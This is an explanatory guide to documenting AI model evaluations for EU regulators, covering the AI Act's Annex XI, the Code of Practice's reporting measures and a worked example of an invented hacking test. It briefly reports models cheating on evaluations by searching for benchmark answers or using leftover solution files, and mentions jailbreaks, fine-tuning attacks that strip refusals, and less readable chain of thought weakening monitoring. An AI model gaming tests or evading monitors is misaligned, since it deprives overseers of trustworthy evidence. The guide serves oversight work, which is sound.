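# Documenting AI model evaluations for regulators: criteria, limitations and results

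## What is model evaluation documentation, and why do regulators ask for it?

Model evaluation documentation is a developer's written account of how it tested an AI model, what the tests showed and where the model falls short. It may be a few lines in a product announcement, a long public report or a confidential file that only a regulator reads. Developers first wrote these accounts voluntarily, but legislators have since made them compulsory for some models. The fullest requirements are in the European Union, whose AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and places it on the market, to keep a record of its testing. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into many products.

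### Models and the products built on them

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find a usable boundary between models and systems. They propose that a model consists of its architecture (the arrangement of calculations) and its trained parameters (the numbers set by training), and that a system is a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By these definitions, GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT, the chatbot through which the public used it in early 2023, was a system.

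Two disputes that Sun and colleagues describe depended on the difference between a model and the product built on it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures to it, although the data may already have been embedded in the model, and disclosures could not remove it.

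The boundary between a model and a system is less clear in testing, because nobody can test a model's parameters without software that gives the model a task and collects its answer. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they meet their duties. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which are the most capable general-purpose models, whose harms could spread widely. Although the chapter does not apply to systems, its signatories accept that they should take into account the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, because both affect what the model does.

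### Kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred chemistry questions that a program marks. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and to compare across models, but they favour tasks that a program can mark. Agentic evaluations are longer practical tasks in which the model is given tools, such as a web browser, and works through many steps on its own, for instance to break into a mock company network. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke failures, perhaps by rewording a forbidden request until the model complies.

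Human uplift studies, often run as randomised trials, compare how well people do a task with the model and with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a controlled trial of this kind that tested whether AI assistance helped people to plan and acquire a biological weapon.

One kind of evaluation cannot replace another. A model could answer virology questions very well and still give a novice little help in a laboratory, and only an uplift study would show this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies in its summary of what the EU code expects.

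### How a score comes about

A developer might sum up its new model's hacking ability in a single line, such as "62% on 200 hacking tasks". This test is invented, but the form is common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual evaluation report as only a model, a benchmark name and a score.

An evaluation result depends on several decisions. The developer chooses the tasks, which might, for example, be small computer systems, each with a planted flaw and a secret string that only a successful intruder can read. It also writes the prompt, the instructions that the model receives. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a review of 68 papers on evaluation reporting, notes that scores can vary significantly with the prompt alone. The developer then sets up a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and memory during the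 test, and decides how long the model may work and how much reasoning effort to allow. The choice of host also matters. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, says that different hosting companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

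The same model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task and how successes are counted. Suppose the model always solves 80 of the 200 tasks, never solves 32, and has an independent 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 88 on every attempt. With one attempt per task, it solves about 124, which is the reported 62%. With five attempts and credit for any success (a metric called pass@5), it solves about 165 and scores 83%. If the developer counts only tasks solved in all five attempts, about 83 qualify and the score is 41%. Someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying would want the 83%, while a company that hopes to rely on the model for security work would care more about the 41%.

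Finally, evaluators need a way to grade the attempts. For the hacking tasks, a program can check whether the model found the secret string. Another language model often grades open-ended answers, and the network of testing bodies advises evaluators to check a sample of its grades against human judgement. Graders can also count a task as solved when the model did no hacking. The same guide lists cases where models searched online for a benchmark's answers or found solution files left in the test environment.

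From "62% on 200 hacking tasks", then, a regulator cannot tell:

- which version of the model the developer tested, and whether customers will get that version;
- whether the tasks resemble real attacks or classroom exercises, and how a skilled person would do on them;
- whether the model had met the tasks, or their solutions, in its training data;
- what tools, time and reasoning effort it had, and how much work went into elicitation, that is, into bringing out the most it can do;
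- whether safeguards such as refusal training and output filters were active (the 76 unsolved tasks might be 76 refusals, which a user with a clever prompt could get round);
- whether the figure rests on one attempt per task, an average or the best of several;
- how the grader worked, and whether anyone read the transcripts for signs of cheating;
- how far the score would move if the developer ran the test again;
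- which score would have led the developer to hold the model back.

The last gap, a missing evaluation criterion, is the most awkward for an authority. An evaluation criterion is the rule for deciding which results count as passing, failing or reaching a level of concern. Without one, an authority cannot tell whether a result of 62% is reassuring or alarming. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes a question about the criterion near the top of its checklist.

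The name of a well-known benchmark does not fully describe the test that was run. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company changed ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, to use open-ended questions. OpenAI had a good reason, which was to make the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who knows only the published version would misread the score. Reports also usually omit settings. Reuel and colleagues applied their scheme to about 102,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic item needed to reproduce them.

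### To evaluate, to document, to submit, to publish

A law can require a developer to evaluate a model, document the evaluation, submit the documentation to an authority, or publish it. Discussions of AI regulation often confuse these requirements. In the hacking test example, the developer has evaluated its model once the 200 tasks have run, even if nobody wrote down the settings. It has documented the evaluation once it has a file that would let an outsider understand the 62%, even if it never shares that file. It submits the documentation by giving the file to an authority, usually in confidence, and publishes it by making some version public.

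The EU rules show how much the four can differ. Article 55 of the AI Act explicitly requires model evaluations, but only from providers of models with systemic risk. The duty to document is wider. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers of general-purpose models must keep an up-to-date record of the testing process and the evaluation results, with an exception for open-source models that carry no systemic risk. They must give the record to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, or to national authorities, but only on request. Signatories of the code report to the AI Office without waiting for a request. The only document that Article 53 requires providers to publish is a summary of the content used for training, which does not cover test results. Providers must also give companies that want to build the model into their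 own products enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but they do not have to make that information public.

Therefore, neither a polished public report nor the lack of one proves whether a provider has met its duty to document.

Safety is another reason to keep submission and publication separate. A detailed account of how testers got weapons knowledge out of a model would help people who want to misuse that knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. A regulator can then know more than the public does, and the public has some assurance that an outsider has looked at the details.

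### Why regulators want the paperwork

A regulator can buy access to an AI model, but only to the finished product with its safeguards on. The developer also has the version without safeguards, the earlier versions, the logs of every run and a record of the settings it tried and dropped. Outside testers often get limited access, little information and little time.

There is also usually no second measurement to compare with the developer's own. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Differences in test set-up, rather than dishonesty, could explain much of this, but a regulator can't tell without a description of the tests.

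Developers also have an interest in the results of their own evaluations. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that organisations evaluating the safety of their own models have commercial reasons to deploy them, and that in-house testing is structurally incapable of ensuring safety. If in-house testing were worthless, there would be no point in documenting it carefully. The case for documentation rests on a weaker premise, that an interested party can still produce good evidence if someone else can check it.

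McCaslin and colleagues recall that, in other industries, Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A documentation requirement would not stop a company determined to deceive, although a specific false statement is easier to catch than a vague one. Its everyday use is probably to prevent omissions made in haste. Developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams testing at once, and a fixed list of what to record makes them less likely to leave out details such as whether filters were on during a test.

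Documentation written before release also cannot cover everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

### From model cards to system cards

The practice can be traced fairly exactly to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which circulated in October 2018 and appeared at a conference in January 2019. In it, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. They had face recognition in mind. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have learned this from the documentation, which contained very little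 about performance. Makers of electronic components, the paper notes, had long supplied datasheets showing how a part behaves under different conditions.

The proposed card had nine sections, from basic details and intended use through metrics and test data to caveats. Above all, Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down their results by group, and by combinations such as age and race together, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some people. They filled in two example cards, for models that detect smiles in photographs and toxic comments. They intended the cards partly for policymakers, who could learn from them how a model "may fail or succeed in ways that impact people".

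Two pages can cover a good deal about the performance of a smile detector, which has a single task, but a general-purpose model has no such short list of uses. Dhar and colleagues observe that the original model card guidance does not tell developers to link each tested ability to its benchmark, prompt and metric, and that it has no dedicated place for safety tests. Developers have expanded the format, and many now issue a "system card", which *Policy Cards* (2025) describes as summarising risks, safeguards and performance for the deployed system rather than for the model alone. However, "model card", "system card" and "safety card" can all refer to the same sort of report. Much of the information is also published elsewhere. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes documentation scattered across white papers, code repositories, cards and blog posts, which developers often fail to update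 when the model changes.

In September 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) reported that evaluations were voluntary and left to companies' discretion, with no agreed terminology or set of methods. The European Commission confirms that the EU's rules for general-purpose models have since begun to apply, so providers in Europe have to describe their tests to their regulator before the field has agreed on how to do so. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology inviting comments by March 2026 on a draft guide to benchmark testing, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

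## What does the EU AI Act require a provider to write down about its evaluations?

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation that Article 53 requires. Section 1 of the Annex applies to every general-purpose model. Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk, and its first point contains the detailed rule on describing evaluations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models. CSET lists the article's other duties as assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model physically and digitally secure.

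### Which models the rule covers

The Act sorts models mainly by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications) used to train them. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days.

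The Act defines a model with systemic risk as one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the higher figure is presumed to meet this definition, though its provider can contest the presumption. CSET treats the figure as the definition itself.

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the Code's full text, contains a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs, including Zacherl, who led the drafting of the safety chapter. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to use its powers to limit the duties to the most advanced models, for instance by updating the threshold.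 Both numbers could be right, since one provider can release many models, but hundreds of models would probably come from more than 15 companies.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company can also become a provider by modifying someone else's model, but only if the modification is significant. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

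| | Every general-purpose model | Additional rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (indicative) | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Part of Annex XI | Section 1 | Section 2 |
| Required record of evaluations | Testing process and results, under Article 53 | Detailed description of strategies and results, and of adversarial testing where applicable |
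| Matching part of the Code | Transparency chapter, with the Model Documentation Form | Safety chapter, Measure 10.1 |
| Open-source exception | Yes | No |

### The wording of Section 2

Point 1 requires a "detailed description" of evaluation strategies and results. The Act does not define "detailed", but the Code uses "high-level description" for the summaries that signatories may have to publish and "detailed description" for the evaluation file that they keep for the AI Office. A provider that stored only its public summary would therefore have too little. The Code also links the level of detail to the level of risk, so a test used to decide whether a model is safe to release needs a fuller account than a routine check during training.

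An **evaluation strategy** explains what the provider tests, why and how, and what decisions will depend on the results. For the 200 hacking tasks of the earlier example, the strategy would explain why the provider tested hacking, which kind of attacker it had in mind and why these tasks resemble that attacker's work. A table of scores does not include this information. The Act requires **results** without a qualifier such as "main" or "final", which suggests that a provider cannot include only the favorable ones.

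Point 1 then requires strategies to include "evaluation criteria, metrics and the methodology on the identification of limitations". In the hacking example, the metric is the share of tasks solved, and the criterion is the score at which the provider would add safeguards or delay the release. Signatories of the Code should find the criterion easier to supply, because they must already define measurable risk tiers for each of the main dangers, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They can then record the score that would place the model in each tier.

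Point 2 adds a description of adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, "where applicable". A provider of a model with systemic risk can hardly argue that this does not apply to it, because Article 55 expressly includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" in the duty to evaluate. The qualifier more plausibly allows for differences in the kind of testing that suits a given model. The Code mentions two kinds of attack on safeguards: jailbreaking, which uses prompts that get round a model's refusals, and fine-tuning attacks, which retrain the model to remove them.

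### Do public protocols come first?

The description must be based on "available public evaluation protocols and tools or otherwise of other evaluation methodologies". An evaluation protocol is the written procedure for running and scoring a test. "Or otherwise" could mean "or, failing that", which would let a provider use its own methods only when no suitable public protocol exists, or it could mean "or in some other way", which would let the provider choose freely.

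The wording gives some support to ranking public protocols above other methodologies. A lawyer could argue that "otherwise" must add something, because "or other evaluation methodologies" would have been enough to put the two on an equal footing. The word "available" also fits a rule that applies whenever a public protocol exists. Article 55 supports this reading too, since it requires evaluation in line with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A ranking would also help the AI Office, because two models are easier to compare if both providers used the same published procedure, and anyone can look up what that procedure involves.

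However, the sentence contains no condition such as "where none exists" and no duty to explain a departure from public protocols. Drafters who wanted a strict order could easily have added either. "Standardised" does not mean public, because several laboratories could agree on a test and keep its questions secret. They might do so because a model can learn the answers to a published test during training. Some tests, such as those that touch on classified weapons knowledge, cannot be public at all. A strict order would push providers towards weaker tests for the most serious risks, which would conflict with Article 55's state-of-the-art requirement.

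The Code requires methods that suit the model and the risk, and it does not give priority to public protocols. Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and stand-in tests for classified material. Its glossary lists publicly available tools as one way to show that a result is reproducible, meaning that others can obtain consistent results under the same conditions. Another way is to give the AI Office secure access to the test data, code and methods.

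Free choice is the better reading, mainly because a ranking would work against the purpose of testing for serious risks. A provider that passes over a well-known public test in favour of its own should still expect the AI Office to ask why, and signatories to the Code must in any case keep their justifications for relying on particular methods. In practice, the dispute therefore matters most for a provider that has not signed the Code, uses private tests and has recorded no reason for doing so.

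### Limitations of the model, or of the test?

The Act does not specify whether "the methodology on the identification of limitations" refers to limitations of the model or of the test. For example, a model may be unable to carry out an attack with many steps, or the test may be too short to show whether it can.

Annex XI is about documenting a model, which favours the first meaning. Article 53 also uses the word in this sense when it refers to a model's "capabilities and limitations". The Code's requirement of open-ended testing fits this meaning too, because signatories must look for unexpected behaviour and for the boundaries of the model's capabilities.

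The structure of point 1 suggests that "limitations" means limitations of the test, because they are listed as part of an evaluation strategy alongside criteria and metrics, which are both features of the testing. Article 53 refers explicitly to the model's limitations, whereas point 1 doesn't mention the model when it refers to limitations. The Code similarly requires signatories, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to leave a safety margin for the "limitations, changes, and uncertainties" of several things, including the assessment itself. Its example is under-elicitation, a failure to bring out all that the model can do.

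The safest course is to document the limitations of both the model and the test, for practical as well as legal reasons. In the hacking example, the model left 76 of the 200 tasks unsolved. It may have lacked the skill, which is a limitation of the model, or the harness may have cut it off after ten minutes, which is a limitation of the test. A provider cannot attribute the failures to the model without having checked for limitations in the test. The distinction also matters for safety. A file that covered only the model's limitations could be largely reassuring, because it would report findings such as an inability to hack but omit flaws in the test that might hide that ability.

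On either reading, the Annex requires the provider to describe its methodology for finding limitations. A paragraph of caveats at the end of a report would not meet this requirement unless the provider also explained how it looked for them.

No authority appears to have settled either dispute. The closest to an official view is the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025 on the Code. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission found that the Code addresses the documentation duties in both sections of Annex XI. The Code does not rank public protocols first, so the opinion is some evidence that the Commission does not insist on a ranking. The evidence is weak because the Commission assessed the Code as a whole and did not rule on specific wording. The Commission's guidelines show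 how it interprets the Act but are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on EU law.

### What the Code asks signatories to keep

Measure 10.1 of the Code covers Section 2 of the Annex. Signatories must draw up and update four detailed descriptions:

- the model's architecture;
- how the model fits into AI systems, as far as the signatory knows;
- the evaluations conducted under the safety chapter, "including their results and strategies";
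- the safety measures that the signatory has put in place.

Signatories give this file to the AI Office on request and keep it for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. It is separate from the Model Report, which they send to the Office when they release a model.

The phrase "under the safety chapter" limits which evaluations Measure 10.1 requires a provider to document. The chapter requires a full round of evaluation before release and lighter tests, which need not be as rigorous, at set points during development. Read literally, Measure 10.1 covers both, as well as evaluations by independent external evaluators, who under the Code must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. It would not cover a coding benchmark that a provider ran only to advertise its model. The Annex has no such limit, and Article 53 requires a record of testing in general,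 so a provider would be unwise to leave ordinary capability tests undocumented.

A signatory that releases a model in October 2026 must keep the documentation until at least October 2036. By then, the provider may no longer offer the model and the people who ran the tests may have left. The measure does not require signatories to keep a working copy of the model or of the test software. An official who opens the file years later may therefore have to rely on the description alone, which is a strong reason to write down settings that seem obvious at the time.

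Signatories must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessment and why they chose their methods. They do not have to keep this material in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This is a sensible way to save work on records such as meeting notes, but a justification that a provider reconstructs after a request is less convincing than one it wrote before seeing the results.

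### The Model Documentation Form

For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the relevant part of the Code is the transparency chapter. In its introduction, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) presents the Model Documentation Form as an easy way to compile the information that the Act requires. According to the news site The Decoder, the Form's subjects include model architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy consumption. Signatories may use another format, but they must document at least the information on the Form. Article 53 itself requires providers to record the testing process and results, so filling in the Form does not replace that duty.

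The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities, or "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products. Signatories should give downstream providers the items marked for them without being asked. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, the signatory normally has 14 days to supply it. When the authorities request information, they must state the legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary for their task. Recipients must keep the information confidential.

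Signatories must update the documentation when the model changes and keep earlier versions of it, again until 10 years after the model's release. Without those versions, nobody could tell whether a reported score of 62% described the model that customers used in a given month.

### Does following the Code prove compliance?

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter, so it has committed to Measure 10.1 but must show by other means that it meets the transparency duties. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, and the Commission expects them to report how they plan to comply.

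Article 53 of the Act allows providers to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, but it attaches the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. CSET therefore overstates the Code's effect when it describes a "presumption of conformity" as a strong incentive to sign and writes that EU regulators will assume that adherence to the Code demonstrates compliance with the Act. According to the Code's own text, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". That sentence alone would not rule out a presumption, because the AI Office could presume compliance and still allow evidence against it.

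Signing the Code still has legal value. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of demonstrating compliance offer. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the Code "does not provide legal certainty". Both can be true because a signatory can be more certain of its position than a non-signatory and still lack a guarantee.

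Article 56, as quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, also lets the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and so give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission's page on the Code reports the finding of adequacy but mentions no such act.

The Code's limited legal weight matters for evaluation files because Measure 10.1 is shorter than the rule it implements. It mentions strategies and results, but not the criteria, metrics and search for limitations named in Annex XI. A signatory could argue that "strategies" includes all three, as it does in the Annex. But a signatory that left them out of its file could not use the shorter wording of Measure 10.1 as a defence, because the AI Office could still find a breach of Annex XI.

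## What must the report to the AI Office contain?

Under Measure 10.1, a provider keeps its evaluation file until the AI Office asks for it. But Commitment 7 of the Code requires signatories to send the Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. In this report, the provider must argue that the model's risks are acceptable and include the supporting test results.

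Measures 7.1 to 7.5 list the report's contents, and Measures 7.6 and 7.7 deal with updates and delivery. One report can cover several models if the work on one model's risks cannot be understood without the others. A provider can refer to material it has already sent the Office instead of repeating it, and small and mid-sized companies may give less detail.

The Code does not set a layout for the Model Report, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) outlines one. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, wrote it mainly as a template for the Framework, the standing document in which a signatory sets out its risk tiers and safety procedures. The template's Model Report has five parts: model description, reasons for proceeding, systemic risk documentation, external reports, and material changes to the risk landscape. These follow Measures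 7.1 to 7.5 in order, so an official could check such a report against the Code one measure at a time. METR warns that the template may not comply fully with the Code.

### The model and the reasons for releasing it

Under Measure 7.1, the provider must describe the model's architecture, training and capabilities, as well as its propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (the tools and access it has). It must also list the versions on the market or in use and explain how their safeguards and risks differ. With this list, a reader can match each test result to a product. The provider must also describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which could reveal, for instance, that a model helped grade its successor's safety tests.

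The same measure covers the model specification, an account of how the provider intends the model to behave. It includes the principles the model should follow, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt, which is the instructions the model receives before a user types anything. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief, suggests looking for omissions by comparing the specification with the provider's advertisements, its Framework and the evaluations in the Model Report. If a company advertises its model to security testers but the specification doesn't cover hacking requests, the specification is probably incomplete.

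Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margin. The provider must also explain how it decided to go ahead, and whether governments, external evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision.

The report must also name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For a hacking test, the provider might write that its conclusion holds only until someone publishes a harness that greatly raises the model's score. If that happens, the provider has grounds to update the report. Providers therefore write some of their own triggers for updates, and they have a reason to keep them vague. An official should be wary of a condition such as "if new information emerges", because nobody could say when it had been met.

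### The test results and how the provider obtained them

Measure 7.3 first requires the provider to describe how it identified the risks, how each could lead to harm, and how likely and severe that harm would be. Under the Code, the provider can express these estimates in many forms, from a label such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities and losses in euros.

The provider must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when it is fully elicited. The larger the gap, the more the case for release depends on the safeguards. If the gap is large, a successful jailbreak or theft of the model's parameters could invalidate that case, so the reader should examine the safeguard tests closely.

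The provider must then report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". As under Annex XI, it cannot report only the favourable ones, although it still has some room to decide which tests are relevant. With the results, it must describe:

- **How it ran and scored the tests, and the tasks in them.** A reader can check how realistic the tasks were and whether cheating could have earned credit.
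- **How it elicited the model.** A low score after an afternoon's work is weaker evidence of safety than the same score after a month's work.
- **How the scores compare with human baselines, where applicable.** A score of 62% has a different meaning if skilled people need ten minutes for each task than if they need two days.
- **How the scores compare across model versions.** The comparison can reveal a sudden jump in ability since the last release, or a gap between the version that the provider tested and the one that it sells.
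- **How the scores compare across settings.** If the score keeps rising as the model gets more time or more attempts, the provider has probably not found its limit.

For each relevant evaluation, the provider must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, such as transcripts. These let an official see what the model did without relying on the provider's summary. Random selection matters because a provider could otherwise choose its most flattering transcripts. However, the Code does not say how to make the selection or how to prove that it was random. The provider must also include any other transcript that is important for understanding a risk.

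Five samples are enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. Suppose the model cheated on 20 of the 200 hacking tasks. Five transcripts drawn at random would contain no cheating about 59% of the time, whereas 50 would almost always contain at least one case. The AI Office can ask for more random samples, which would be sensible whenever the decision to release a model depends heavily on one test.

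The measure also covers the access and resources that testers had. Elsewhere, the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so if a provider allowed only four, a reader would want to know why. External evaluators can send this information directly to the Office, which makes it harder for a provider to exaggerate how much access it gave them.

The rest of Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe its safeguards and their limitations, and to explain how its security measures protect the model from theft. The provider must also outline how it expects to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. These plans help the Office judge whether the current safety margin will last.

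### The hacking test, documented

To document the invented test of 200 hacking tasks, the provider first needs a risk tier. In an example from the August 2025 version of METR's template, a model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose the provider has adopted this tier in its Framework. The table gives examples of bad and adequate documentation for the test.

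| Field | Poor entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and criterion | We tested the model's cyber skills to confirm that it is safe. | We tested whether the model reaches the cyber tier in our Framework, which is 50% on tasks that take a median expert eight hours. Before testing, we set our own limit at 30% to leave a safety margin. |
| Tasks | 200 industry-standard challenges. | 200 unpublished tasks. In each, the model must break into a small computer system and read a secret string. |
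| Model version | Our latest model. | A version of the release model without refusal training or filters. Customers will get a version with both. |
| Elicitation | We used advanced prompting. | The model had a command line, common hacking tools and up to four hours per task, but no internet access. Two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts and tools. We did not fine-tune the model for hacking. |
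| Scoring | Automatic. | A program checked for the secret string. The main score counts one attempt per task. Staff read every successful transcript and found no cheating. |
| Human baseline | The model is below expert level. | Three professional testers timed each task. Median times ranged from 15 minutes to 14 hours, and 40 tasks took at least eight hours. |
| Result | 62%. | The model solved 124 of the 200 tasks (62%), including 6 of the 40 longest (15%). |
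| Other settings | No entry. | With five attempts per task, it solved 165 of the 200 (83%), including 10 of the 40 longest (25%). |
| Other versions | An improvement on our previous model. | The customers' version solved 18 tasks and refused 171. Our previous model, without safeguards, solved 88 (44%) in the same settings. |
| Samples | Available on request. | We attach five transcripts that a random-number generator selected, and one that shows an unexpected method of attack. |
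| Resources | A team of experts. | Four in-house testers worked for 25 business days, with access to the model's written reasoning and raw outputs. |
| Limitations | No entry. | No defender responded to the attacks, and the targets were much smaller than a company network. |
| Conclusion | The model poses no significant cyber risk. | The model scored below our 30% limit on the longest tasks, so we conclude that it has not reached the tier. We would reconsider if better tools or more attempts raised its score to 12 of the 40. |

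Even if every statement in the poor entry were true, a reader could not use it to question the conclusion. The adequate entry shows that the headline figure of 62% does not determine the tier, which depends only on the 40 longest tasks. The model solved 6 of those tasks with one attempt each and 10 with five attempts, close to the limit of 12, so an official would have reason to ask how it would do with 20. The entry still lacks a margin of error for its scores, and the margin could be wide with only 40 tasks.

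An official can also check whether the provider changed the tier to suit the result. Signatories must give the Office their Framework within five business days of approving it, and any later change needs a version number, a date and an explanation.

The sentence about fine-tuning in the adequate entry follows a convention from STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. Where STREAM asks developers to "state whether" they met a condition, they can say that they did, say that they did not, or give details that make the answer clear. If a report did not mention fine-tuning, the reader would have to guess. For some items, developers can also make one general statement that covers a group of tests, so a provider with 30 hacking tests would not always have to repeat the information for each one.

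The row on limitations goes beyond Measure 7.3, which mentions the limitations of safeguards but not those of tests. The November 2025 version of METR's template adds the expected limitations of each evaluation, along with the testers' expertise, their independence and the time they spent. Providers would do well to include the limitations, since Annex XI already requires them to describe how they looked for them.

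### Reports from outsiders

Measure 7.4 requires the provider to include or link to any available reports from outsiders. In METR's template, these are reports by independent external evaluators and outside security reviewers. If an external evaluator measured 75% on a hacking test for which the provider reported 62%, the Office could ask both why their results differ. The provider must respect existing confidentiality agreements and let the outsiders control the publication of their findings. Including a report does not mean that the provider agrees with it.

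The provider must also explain why it chose each evaluator. If it used none, it must show that it qualified for one of two exceptions. The first is for "similarly safe or safer" models. The second is for providers that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but found nobody qualified. A provider that relies on the second exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

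Measure 7.5 requires the provider to report anything about its work that materially changes the risk landscape beyond the individual model, such as a much more efficient architecture or a technique that makes it easier to spread training over many sites. The Code also gives the example of a model whose chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, has become harder for people to read. This would weaken any safeguard that depends on monitoring the reasoning, including at other companies that adopt the technique that caused the change.

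### Delivery and updates

Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The provider can send a public link or use a secure channel that the Office specifies. The provider may redact the report only where the national security laws that apply to the provider require it. For example, an American company that worked with the US government to test its model's knowledge of nuclear weapons might have to withhold some results. The provider may not redact the report to protect trade secrets, but the Office must keep them confidential.

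Nothing in Commitment 7 makes the provider wait for the Office to approve or even read the report before it releases the model.

The provider can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the test results and samples that Measure 7.3 requires. Customers could therefore be using the model for about three weeks while the Office has the provider's argument that it is safe but little of the evidence.

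Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Examples include:

- one of the conditions that the provider named under Measure 7.2 comes about;
- the model gains new abilities or tools, or more computing power when it runs;
- customers start to use the model in materially different ways;
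- a serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one;
- new findings cast doubt on whether the tests reflect behaviour in the real world, or much better test methods appear.

The provider should update the report within a reasonable time. If the update is needed because of a deliberate change, such as giving the model a new tool, the provider must finish the update and a full risk assessment before customers get the change. It must give the Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it.

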